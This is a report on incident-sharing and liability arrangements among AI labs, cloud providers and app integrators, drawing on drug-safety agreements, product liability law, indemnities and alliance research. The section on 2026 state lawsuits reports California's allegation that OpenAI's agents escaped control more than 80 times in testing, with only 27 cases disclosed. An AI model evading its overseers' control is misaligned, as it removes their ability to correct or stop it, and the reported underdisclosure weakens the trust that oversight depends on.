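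Fear of lawsuits may discourage partners from promising more, because a prompt warning could later be used as evidence that the sender knew about a fault. The code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Partners could put the same principle in their contract to govern claims between them, but it would not bind an injured outsider.

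### Warnings between labs and platforms

Reporting incidents to government also does little to warn other companies quickly. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws but let officials share them with other parts of government. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Confidentiality may make labs more candid, but neither law requires a lab that reports a flaw to tell the cloud providers serving the same model.

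The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can fill some of this gap. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Because the members include both labs and the three largest cloud companies, one platform could use this agreement to alert the others to a new jailbreak.

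Sharing through the Forum is voluntary and does not replace a report to the authorities. The Forum also leaves out most integrators, so they would have to hear about a flaw from their lab or cloud provider. Members compete, so they have reasons to withhold embarrassing details, and competition law limits what they may discuss. The Forum is better suited to circulating a description of an attack than to deciding who should investigate a particular customer or file a report.

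### How drug companies share safety reports

The drug industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. One company often develops a medicine and licenses another to sell it in certain countries. A doctor may report a patient's liver failure to the local seller, while the developer needs the report to notice that the same thing is happening elsewhere. The companies therefore sign a *safety data exchange agreement*, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement, which typically provides for:

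- **One global database.** One partner, usually the developer, keeps the complete record of suspected side effects, and the other sends it every case.
- **Named reporters.** The agreement names each company's safety contacts and specifies which company reports to the regulator in each country.
- **Day counts.** Each type of case has a deadline for reaching the other partner, with the shortest for deaths and life-threatening reactions. Day 0 is the day a company first receives the basic facts.
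- **Reconciliation.** The partners regularly compare lists of cases sent and received, and look for any that are missing.
- **Audits.** Each partner may inspect the other's safety work, and regulators may inspect both.

The legal deadlines for drugs take the second company into account. In the United States, the holder of a drug's approval generally has 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction. A distributor named on the label must also report, but can meet that duty by sending the case to the approval holder within five days. European guidance goes further and asks that, wherever possible, the regulator receive the report within 15 days of when the second company first received it. A partner's delay therefore reduces the time left for the official report, whereas under the AI rules it can postpone the deadline.

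A drug company also needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction before it passes a case on. It does not need to prove that the medicine caused the harm. This low threshold produces many false alarms, but it stops a partner from withholding a case while its experts argue about the cause.

The system still fails at times. In 2012, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that inspectors had found about 80,000 reports that Roche had collected through an American patient support programme but had not properly assessed. They included more than 15,000 deaths, many of which may have been unrelated to the medicines. The agency later concluded that the lapse had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines involved. A written agreement had not ensured that staff recognised safety reports, and the failure was discovered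 only through an inspection. Doctors and patients also never report most side effects, which no agreement between companies can correct.

### What AI companies could copy

The low reporting threshold would also work well between companies. A cloud reviewer could send the lab a case as soon as they knew the model version, a reference number for the account, what happened and how they learned of it. The lab would keep one register of cases from every platform and decide which ones to report. The register could leave out prompts and customers' names, and the cloud company could hold the underlying logs until the lab or a regulator had a legal basis for seeing them.

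Partners could set notice periods by working backwards from the strictest legal deadline. If the cloud provider notified the lab within 24 hours, the lab would have at least one day left to meet the EU's two-day rule and two days to meet New York's 72-hour rule, even if a regulator counted from when the cloud reviewer discovered the incident. For immediate danger, partners would need a phone line staffed day and night.

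Comparing AWS's and Anthropic's lists of incidents would take little work. If AWS had sent 14 cases in a month and Anthropic had logged 13, they could find the missing one before the logs expired. The comparison would not reveal incidents that AWS had missed, so audits would still have to test detection, for instance with staged attacks.

Some parts of the drug model fit AI poorly. Drug cases from different countries are easy to combine because a medicine has the same ingredients wherever a company sells it, but a model behaves differently from one product to the next, and the lab may have changed the classifier since the incident. Drug companies code reactions with a shared medical dictionary. The AI industry has no equivalent, although the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could supply part of one. Attackers also try to hide what they are doing, which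 patients with side effects rarely do.

The biggest difference is the second company's legal position. A drug distributor typically has safety duties of its own, and the agreement keeps the two companies from duplicating or missing reports. A cloud company that only hosts a model has no such duty under the AI rules, so a contract would have to create one, and the lab would have to negotiate it with a company it depends on for computing power.

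A regulator could make that bargaining easier. The New York office that will receive incident reports may consider additional reporting requirements, including on information-sharing plans. It could require each large lab to send the office its notice arrangements with every company that serves its models, including the hours allowed for each type of event. The rule would bind only the lab, but a lab that had to show officials a ten-day notice period would have a good reason to negotiate a shorter one.

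## Liability and indemnities between partners

The law determines whom a person injured in an incident can sue. The partners can agree by contract how to split the cost, but their contract cannot take away the claim of someone who never signed it.

Suppose an integrator sells a medication app that runs on a lab's model, which a cloud company serves. If the app gives a patient instructions to take a dangerous dose, the patient could sue any of the three companies, but would have to prove different things about each.

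### Negligence and defective components

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Each company is liable for its own carelessness. For example, the integrator may have failed to test the app's advice on doses, the lab may have hidden a known weakness, or the cloud company may have failed to run a filter it had promised.

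The integrator is usually the easiest party to sue, because it chose the use and dealt with the patient, and it cannot blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a US court that let a job applicant argue that Workday, which supplied screening software, had acted as the employer's agent. A supplier can therefore face a claim over its customer's decisions.

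A lab is likely to reply that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI made this argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts ask whether a company could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though it can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

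Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Under a widely followed American rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. The supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when somebody else builds a bad product with it. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that sometimes gets doses wrong is a defective component or a sound one that the integrator used for an unsuitable job.

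The best-known ruling on a model supplier's liability came in May 2025, in a Florida case about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the Character.AI chatbot app. His mother sued Google and the app's developer. The judge let the claim against Google proceed because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided essential infrastructure. Google could therefore be liable as a component manufacturer, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The judge also rejected the argument that the strict liability claim should be dismissed because the chatbot was software and not a physical product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

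A cloud company that only hosts a model has less reason to worry about that ruling, because it has a better argument that it took no part in designing the product. Google and Character.AI had unusually close ties. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* explains that Character.AI's technology originated at Google, which later licensed it, hired key engineers and supplied cloud services. Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge also had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a trial.

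### When one company cannot pay its share

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole award from any one of the companies liable for the harm. That company can then seek contribution from the others. Many US states have limited joint and several liability, which matters most when one company is bankrupt.

Suppose a jury awards the patient $6 million for medical care and lost income and $4 million for pain and suffering. It assigns 70% of the fault to the integrator, which has no money, and 30% to the lab.

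| Rule | Lab pays | Patient never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | $10 million | $0 |
| California's rule for negligence, under which only economic losses are joint | $7.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Each company pays only its own share, as in most Florida negligence cases | $3 million | $7 million |

The lab's right to contribution is worthless in this example. Full joint liability makes the lab bear the risk that its customer goes bankrupt, while the rule in the last row makes the patient bear it.

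### The EU's new product rules

By 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer authorised its integration and the component made the product defective.

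The patient could therefore sue the integrator and, if the model itself was defective, the lab. Each would be liable for the full amount. The lab could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the app's design or the integrator's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as a modifier can become a provider under the AI Act.

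The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove a case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale when they judge whether it is defective. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier labs are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and no contract can limit any of these rights.

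Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss. Property and data used solely for work are excluded. A company that loses money because of a faulty agent must rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The cloud company's liability is uncertain. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls or authorises its integration. Running a model's inference might qualify, but courts have yet to decide.

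### How far the 2026 state lawsuits reach

The states that sued OpenAI in 2026 have mostly not sued its partners. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman as defendants, and mentions Microsoft as an investor. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

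Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

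California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

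California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

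The partners are probably absent because of the claims the states chose. Most of these claims concern what OpenAI told the public or how it tested its own models, and selling access to a model does not by itself make a cloud company responsible for either. An order that delayed or changed a model would still affect every company that sells it, but an order about ChatGPT alone might not cover the same model in a partner's product.

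In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued Microsoft along with OpenAI and Altman. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports the estate's claim that Microsoft reviewed and approved GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reports the further allegation that Microsoft did so "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Naming Microsoft as a defendant in such suits is still unusual. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved coordinating twelve ChatGPT injury suits. The seven plaintiffs or families who had asked for coordination named only OpenAI companies and Altman.

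The Adams suit shows a drawback of joint release reviews. A cloud company that examines and approves a model gives plaintiffs a reason to sue it, so it may be safer for the company to skip the review and say that it only supplied computers. The component rule creates the same incentive because a supplier's liability can depend on whether it took a substantial part in integration. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring partners to carry out a basic review, and could also let a partner use a careful review as evidence in its defence.

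### What the published indemnities cover

In their 2025 standard terms, the major providers promise to cover customers mainly against intellectual property claims, such as a novelist's complaint that a model copied her book.

| Company | What its indemnity covers | Main conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claims that its service, training data or API outputs infringe intellectual property | Excludes claims caused by fine-tuning, modification or combination with other products; excludes outputs if the customer disabled or ignored safety features |
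| Anthropic | Claims that paid use of its service, its training data or its outputs infringe intellectual property | Excludes claims caused by the customer's modifications or inputs, or by combination with other technology |
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over outputs of its Copilots and Azure OpenAI | Customer must keep filters on and, on Azure OpenAI, carry out required steps such as testing and adding a protective system prompt |
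| AWS | Intellectual property claims over outputs of Amazon's own models and certain other AI services | Excludes claims caused by fine-tuning, and cases where the customer disabled filters |
| Google | Intellectual property claims over its training data and the outputs of listed AI services | Excludes cases where the customer bypassed filters or knew the output was likely to infringe |

AWS's indemnity does not cover Claude on Bedrock, so customers who use it depend on Anthropic's, under terms Anthropic wrote for Bedrock. Large customers can negotiate better terms. The indemnities between labs and their cloud partners are mostly secret.

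None of the five standard indemnities would cover the injured patient's claim. Some terms also require the customer to indemnify the provider. OpenAI's business customers agree to cover third-party claims against it related to their own applications, and AWS's customers do the same for claims over their use of its services. If the patient sued OpenAI over the medication app, OpenAI could ask the integrator to pay.

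The integrator could recover little by arguing that the model was at fault. All five companies generally limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions that usually include the intellectual property indemnity. An integrator that paid a lab $2 million in that period and lost a $30 million injury case could recover at most about $2 million. It might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses.

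This division makes some sense because the lab chose the training data, so it is best placed to prevent copyright claims, while the integrator knows whether its users are patients or programmers. But the integrator also has to pay for harm caused by weaknesses in the model that it could not have found. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should keep the business user primarily responsible but also allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The standard terms follow that principle for copyright but not for injuries.

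An indemnity can also encourage safety work. Under Microsoft's conditions, for example, a customer that switches off the filters loses its protection. But this motivates customers only as much as they fear a copyright suit, and a company that builds a medication app has far more reason to worry about wrong doses. An integrator would have a much better reason to test its app and keep the filters on if the lab covered part of the cost of injuries caused by its model on those conditions.

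### The judgment-proof problem

Liability encourages care only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause tends to take too little care, because it ignores the part of the loss it could not pay.

Suppose the medication app could cause $100 million of harm and the integrator has $10 million in assets. The figures below are invented and leave out the effect of safety spending on those assets.

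| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected total cost | Expected cost to the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Basic testing | $0.5 million | 4% | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Thorough testing | $2 million | 1% | $3 million | $2.1 million |

Thorough testing is best overall, but basic testing is cheapest for the integrator. The integrator would choose thorough testing only if it had more than $50 million to lose. If it had less than about $8.3 million to lose, it would not test at all.

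A rich partner can correct this if the law makes it pay the rest of the damages. Under full joint and several liability, the lab would have to pay the remaining $90 million. Thorough testing would reduce the chance of harm by three percentage points, saving the lab $2.7 million on average. The extra testing would cost the integrator a net $1.2 million, so the lab could pay it $2 million to test thoroughly and both would gain, though the lab would need some way to check the work. If the lab were instead liable only for its own 30% share, it would save just $0.9 million, which is less than the integrator's net cost, and the two would not agree. A rule about who compensates victims after harm occurs can therefore determine how much testing a product gets beforehand.

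An indemnity from a small customer gives the lab little protection against a large claim. With the same figures, the integrator's promise to cover all of the lab's losses would be worth at most $10 million. An unconditional indemnity from the lab to the integrator would be worse for safety, because the integrator would have no financial reason to test.

Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set premiums accordingly. But insurers have been wary of AI, and standard American policy wording has included optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent could deter companies from using agents if they cannot practically manage or insure the risk.

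Labs may also cause more harm than they can pay for. A lab that might cause a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars is in much the same position as the small integrator. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state suits and 29 copyright suits against OpenAI, enough that lawyers should consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy would work. The number of suits is a poor guide to what courts will award, but plaintiffs who doubt that a lab can pay have good reason to look for a claim against its cloud partner.

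### What the Deepwater Horizon indemnities could not shift

The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was a major test of indemnities between companies. It killed 11 workers and caused a large oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

BP and Transocean had divided responsibility for pollution by where it began. Transocean would pay for pollution that started on the rig, above the water's surface, and BP would pay for oil from the well, whoever was at fault. BP had made Halliburton a similar promise. After the spill, BP argued that it should not have to protect contractors that had been grossly negligent.

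In January 2012, Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had to cover third parties' compensation claims over oil from the well, even if the contractors had been grossly negligent. But the indemnities did not cover punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, because letting a company pass these on would defeat their purpose of punishing and deterring it. In 2014, Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. By then, Transocean had agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, which it could not pass on to BP.

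If courts took the same approach to AI, a lab and its partner could agree on who compensates injured users, but neither could transfer the kind of civil penalties that the states want from OpenAI. Both would therefore still have some incentive to be careful, even under a generous indemnity. However, the rulings came from one trial judge applying maritime law, and other courts may rule differently.

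AI companies could also copy BP and Transocean, which divided the risk by where the oil came from. That is easier to establish than how careful everybody was. A lab and an integrator could agree to repeat the harmful request on the unmodified model, with the lab's default settings. The lab would pay if the model usually gave the same dangerous answer, and the integrator would pay if the answer appeared only with its system prompt or fine-tuning. The contract would have to set the number of attempts, since a model's answers vary, and require the lab to keep the old version available for testing.

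### Who paid for the Bolt's batteries

In 2020 and 2021, General Motors (GM) recalled every Chevrolet Bolt electric car it had built, about 140,000, because the batteries could catch fire. LG Energy Solution had made the cells and LG Electronics had assembled them into modules. The fires could start when a cell had two rare manufacturing defects at once, a torn anode tab and a folded separator.

Drivers dealt with GM, which had to run the recall and told them to park outdoors. GM first tried to control the problem with software that limited charging and looked for warning signs, but some cars caught fire after receiving an update, and GM then had to replace battery modules. Similarly, an integrator that adds filters to a flawed model may find that only the lab can repair it.

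GM expected the Bolt recall to cost about $2 billion. In October 2021, it announced that LG would reimburse it for up to $1.9 billion. The companies reached that agreement within two months of the final recall, without a trial. Bolt owners still had claims against both, and in 2024 GM and the LG companies agreed to settle them for $150 million.

GM's settlement with LG was easier to reach than one over an AI model would be. Engineers could open a battery cell and find the defect, LG could afford to pay, and the companies were building battery factories together, so each had a lot to lose from a long fight. An integrator with a small account has no such leverage over a lab, and standard terms would limit its claim to a year's fees. A large cloud partner has more leverage because the lab needs its computers and customers, so it might get a settlement like GM's even if the contract did not require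 one.

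## What studies of business alliances find about control, renegotiation and termination

The quick settlement between GM and LG is only one case, so it is a poor guide to how partners usually behave. Researchers have compared hundreds of alliances, in which independent companies agree to work together, and joint ventures, which the partners own together. The studies that examine contracts mostly concern biotechnology, because American securities rules require listed companies to disclose important agreements, and a deal with a large drug company is almost always important to a small research company.

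These deals resemble AI partnerships in some ways. In both, a research company whose work is hard to predict gives up some control to a much larger company, which supplies money and helps sell the result.

### Who gets control

In theory, a company short of money may give up control that it would have used better than its partner. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, tested this on biotechnology contracts. In a random sample of 200 alliances, they identified 25 control rights that either side might hold, according to The Business of Biotechnology. These included the rights to manufacture the drug, market it alone and shelve the project.

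Research companies with more revenue and financial resources gave up fewer of these rights. In their supplemental materials, Lerner and Merges report that the result held after they accounted for the year of signing and earlier dealings between the partners. They also checked whether contracts handed over all the rights together. Only 10 of the 300 possible pairs of rights usually appeared together, so the number of rights given up measures how much control a company gave up. But this count gives every right the same weight, and the right to shelve a project may matter more than several others combined.

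Theory suggests that researchers should have more control early in a project, when their effort is hardest to specify, but in simple comparisons they had less control at that stage. This may be because companies with early projects also tend to be poor, and Lerner and Merges call this part of their evidence ambiguous.

Their case studies show how a company short of money can end up giving its partner more control. In January 1978, the drug-delivery company ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and took eight of its eleven board seats, a super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects, and a veto over other alliances. ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until the company ran short of cash, so it raised money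 on the stock market first. The deal it signed seven months later gave it an equal say in American marketing strategy.

Ciba-Geigy's rights gave it less control than they appeared to. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) describes how ALZA's scientists grew tired of waiting for the review panels and went directly to senior Ciba-Geigy managers for permission to work with other companies. Ciba-Geigy also found the contract's detailed reporting and monitoring requirements very hard to enforce. It became reluctant to share its own technology, and the alliance ended in late 1981. A joint safety board could lose authority in the same way if its reviews were slow and an executive could grant exceptions.

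Partners also trade control for money. Repligen, a small drug developer, kept control of manufacturing in its 1992 deal with Eli Lilly. In return, it accepted a lower royalty than the companies had planned, though it would also earn a margin on the drug it supplied. An AI lab with few control rights may likewise have received better financial terms for giving them up, so a list of rights alone can make a deal look more one-sided than it was.

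### Deals signed when money is scarce

Comparing rich and poor research companies can mislead, because the poor ones may also have worse science. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, partly avoided this problem by comparing good and bad years for raising money, since no small company can cause a stock market slump. They studied 200 agreements that biotechnology companies signed between 1980 and 1995.

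Agreements signed in lean years more often gave the larger partner most of the control, and they were significantly less successful. An earlier version of the study, *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), links the worse results specifically to lean-year agreements that gave the larger partner most of the control. If hard times alone explained those results, the other lean-year agreements should have done badly too. The pattern fits the theory that a shortage of money can lead partners to give control to the wrong company.

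The evidence is still indirect, because a company with a promising drug can often wait for the market to recover, while a company with a weak one may have to accept a partner's terms. Approved products were also rare in every kind of deal. By December 1998, only 14% of the 200 alliances, about 28, had produced one, so a few drugs could change the comparison.

Partners were disproportionately likely to renegotiate deals signed in lean years once financial markets improved. This suggests that the control terms a research company accepts when it is weak aren't necessarily permanent. But a lab that gave up its right to withdraw a model could go years without it before it was strong enough to ask for it back.

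A lab's size is a poor measure of its financial strength. Venture capitalists sometimes estimate a company's "fume date", the day it will run out of money at its present rate of spending. A lab with billions in revenue but much larger computing bills could run out sooner than a small company with modest costs, and so could be under more pressure to accept a partner's terms.

### The right to walk away

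Drug companies worry that researchers will take their money and spend it on other projects. Lerner and Malmendier (2008 version; final version 2010) found good reason for this concern. The typical research company had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years. Its patents also cited about twice as many scientific articles and other non-patent works as its partner's patents did, a sign of more academic interests.

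A contract can prevent this diversion if it names the drug and lists the experiments. Otherwise, the drug company may ask for the right to end the deal at any time and keep broad rights to the results. In an example with invented figures, if the researchers concentrate on the agreed drug, it will be worth 100 to the drug company, and their side discoveries will be worth 10 to the researchers. If they do more academic work instead, the drug will be worth 40 and the side discoveries 30. The drug company can see which they are doing but could not prove it in court. Without a termination right, the researchers will do more academic work, because the side discoveries will then be worth 30 to them instead of 10.

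Now suppose the drug company pays the researchers 15 only if it keeps working with them. If it ends the deal, it takes all the rights but loses the researchers' help, so it gets only half the drug's value. It also gets a fifth of the value of the side discoveries.

| Researchers' work | Drug company's payoff if it continues | Drug company's payoff if it ends the deal | What the researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
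| Agreed drug | 100 − 15 = 85 | 50 + 2 = 52 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| Academic work | 40 − 15 = 25 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 0 |

The researchers do the agreed work because they expect the drug company to continue if they do and leave if they drift. The payment must be large enough to make the threat to leave believable, but small enough to make the promise to continue believable. If the payment is 10, the drug company would continue even after drift, because it gets 30 by continuing and 26 by leaving. If the payment is 50, it would leave even after good work, because it gets 52 by leaving and 50 by continuing.

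Lerner and Malmendier tested this idea on 580 biotechnology agreements from 1980 to 2001. They treated research as hard to specify in a contract if the agreement named no specific lead drug. Of the agreements without a lead drug, 15% combined an unconditional right to exit with broad rights to the results, compared with 9% of the others. With statistical controls, the odds of this combination were about twice as high when there was no lead drug. The result also held when they compared different deals by the same large drug company.

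The broad rights seem to be essential, because in the 2005 version Lerner and Malmendier found no such link for unconditional exit rights alone. They could not fully rule out that companies without a well-defined drug simply had less bargaining power. Most partners evidently relied on something else, since 85% of the agreements without a specific drug lacked the combination of unconditional exit rights and broad rights.

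A cloud company could use a similar right to make a lab work on the models the company had paid for. The right would work less well for making the lab test those models carefully, because the threat depends on the partner being able to see what the researchers are doing. The right might even discourage safety work. In the example, academic research counts as drift because the drug company gains so little from it. A cloud company might view research that mainly protects outsiders the same way, and a lab that could lose both its funding and its technology would have a reason to do less of it.

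### How long partnerships last

The median biotechnology alliance lasts about three years, according to Lerner and Malmendier. AI partners have made much longer commitments, such as Anthropic's ten-year deal with Amazon, so their safety arrangements have to last through more changes in strategy and management than those in a typical alliance.

Studies of joint ventures usually estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that a venture still running at the start of a year will end during that year. At a constant rate of 10%, 59% of ventures would last five years, compared with 44% at a rate of 15%. Researchers can use this method even if many of the ventures they study are still running when the study ends.

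Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, used a hazard model with industry data and questionnaires to study opposing influences on joint ventures. Partners that exchange favours and expect a long relationship have a reason to cooperate, while some industry conditions encourage them to compete. Kogut concluded that researchers should pay less attention to the individual transaction and more to the partners' wider relationship. That would mean studying all the dealings between a lab and a cloud company, including investment, chips and joint sales, not just the contract that covers a model.

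*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a study of electronics ventures, found that competition between the partners outside the venture was a key predictor of failure. The partners in most large AI partnerships already compete in this way, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

Park and Ungson (1997), in *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, studied 186 joint ventures and found that cultural distance between the partners' countries had no general effect on whether the ventures dissolved. Ventures between American and Japanese companies lasted longer than those between two American companies. The study concerned national culture, so it has little bearing on a cultural clash between a research lab and a large corporation in the same country.

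T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng proposed in 2000 that alliances become unstable when one side of any of three internal tensions gets too strong: cooperation versus competition, rigidity versus flexibility, and short-term versus long-term aims. This is a theory, not a statistical test, but it helps explain why a stricter contract may not make a partnership more stable. A lab and a cloud company that specify every test in advance may have to break their own rules when a new kind of model arrives, but if they specify nothing, each can reinterpret its duties whenever those duties become expensive.

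### What leads partners to renegotiate

*Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* finds that partners change their contract more often after a change in strategy, and when they have fewer arrangements that would make a partner lose out if it later took advantage of the other. Whether the alliance crosses a national border makes no clear difference. A cloud company's decision to build its own frontier model would be a change in strategy, and it could lead the partners to renegotiate even if nobody had complained about safety.

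Renegotiation can improve or weaken safety terms, and these results do not show which is more likely. For example, a lab might use new investors' money to buy back a right to withdraw its models, or a cloud company might demand faster releases in exchange for more computing power. The partners would probably focus mostly on revenue and exclusivity, so safety duties could change as a by-product.

### What happens after a dispute

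*Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) draws on a Western European law firm's files on 102 conflicts between buyers and suppliers from 1991 to 2005. The files run to more than 150,000 pages and include the contracts and 2,293 messages that the companies sent each other during the conflicts, some of which went unanswered.

Malhotra and Lumineau sorted the contract clauses into two groups. *Control clauses* protect a company against a partner who behaves badly, and cover confidentiality, the use of secrets after the deal ends, termination and lawsuits. *Coordination clauses* help well-meaning partners avoid misunderstandings by requiring regular written reports and prompt written notice of any departure from the agreement. The researchers also classified each message by whether it expressed trust in the other company's goodwill, its competence,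 both or neither.

| One more clause of this type | Messages expressing trust in goodwill | Messages expressing trust in competence | Willingness to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Down 5 percentage points | Up 6 points | Lower |
| Coordination | No clear effect | Up 16 points | Higher |

The companies wanted to keep working together in 29 of the 102 cases (28%). For a pair with that average chance, the estimates imply that one more coordination clause would raise the chance to about 58%, while one more control clause would lower it to about 12%. Effects this large from a single clause are hard to believe in so small a sample, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

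Companies that already distrust each other may write more control clauses, so distrust could explain both the clauses and the breakup. Malhotra and Lumineau controlled for the length and quality of earlier dealings, and they got similar results when they excluded every pair that had worked together before. They could not measure unspoken suspicions. They also studied only companies whose disputes had gone to lawyers, so they would have missed any disputes that control clauses prevented.

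A lab and its cloud partner would benefit from incident clauses that require, for example, a call within 24 hours and a monthly comparison of cases. These are coordination clauses, so on this evidence the partners can add them without making each other more suspicious. Audit rights are harder to classify. An earlier analysis of 88 alliances by Jeffrey Reuer and Africa Ariño grouped them with coordination, but the legal experts whom Malhotra and Lumineau consulted doubted that they belonged there. A lab that wants to test its partner's misuse monitoring might therefore present the tests as a shared routine that covers both companies.

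Partners should also agree on such clauses at the start. Only 11 of the 102 contracts changed before the dispute began, and about 95% of the clauses in both groups dated from the start of the deal. These contracts all ended in conflict, so successful partners may revise theirs more often.

Other findings come from the same files. Lumineau and Malhotra (2011), in *Shadow of the contract*, found that a contract's level of detail affects how companies try to resolve a dispute, and that some methods cost more than others. *Working Together and Working It Out* argues that companies with large investments in each other have more reason to settle privately, even after earlier quarrels. A lab and a cloud company fit that description. A private settlement may save the partnership, but it could also hide a safety problem from customers and regulators.

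Lumineau (2017) later developed a theory of how contracts affect both trust and distrust, and again emphasised that any choice of governance involves trade-offs, so the theory does not identify a single best contract for AI partners.

### Why the evidence is limited

An alliance can end without having failed. Repligen and Lilly had a drug candidate in human trials within 13 months. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 and cancelled it three months later, citing changed priorities. A study that counted only endings would group this alliance with ALZA's, which collapsed after years of quarrels. An alliance can also end when one partner buys out the other, and buyouts can have different causes from dissolutions. Park and Ungson's data gave some evidence that cultural distance made buyouts more likely, although it had no general effect on dissolution. Reuer's *Joint venture ownership changes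 and parent firm performance* studied the different ways ventures end and their effects on the parent companies.

An alliance's survival can also be a misleading sign of success. Two companies may stay together because leaving would hurt them both, or because one has stopped asking the other awkward questions about safety.

None of the researchers could assign contracts at random. Companies choose their partners and terms for reasons that also affect the outcome, and statistical controls account only for recorded reasons. The samples also overlap. Josh Lerner co-wrote all the biotechnology studies, which cover many of the same years, and the three studies of disputes use the same 102 cases. Several papers that agree may therefore provide only one or two independent tests.

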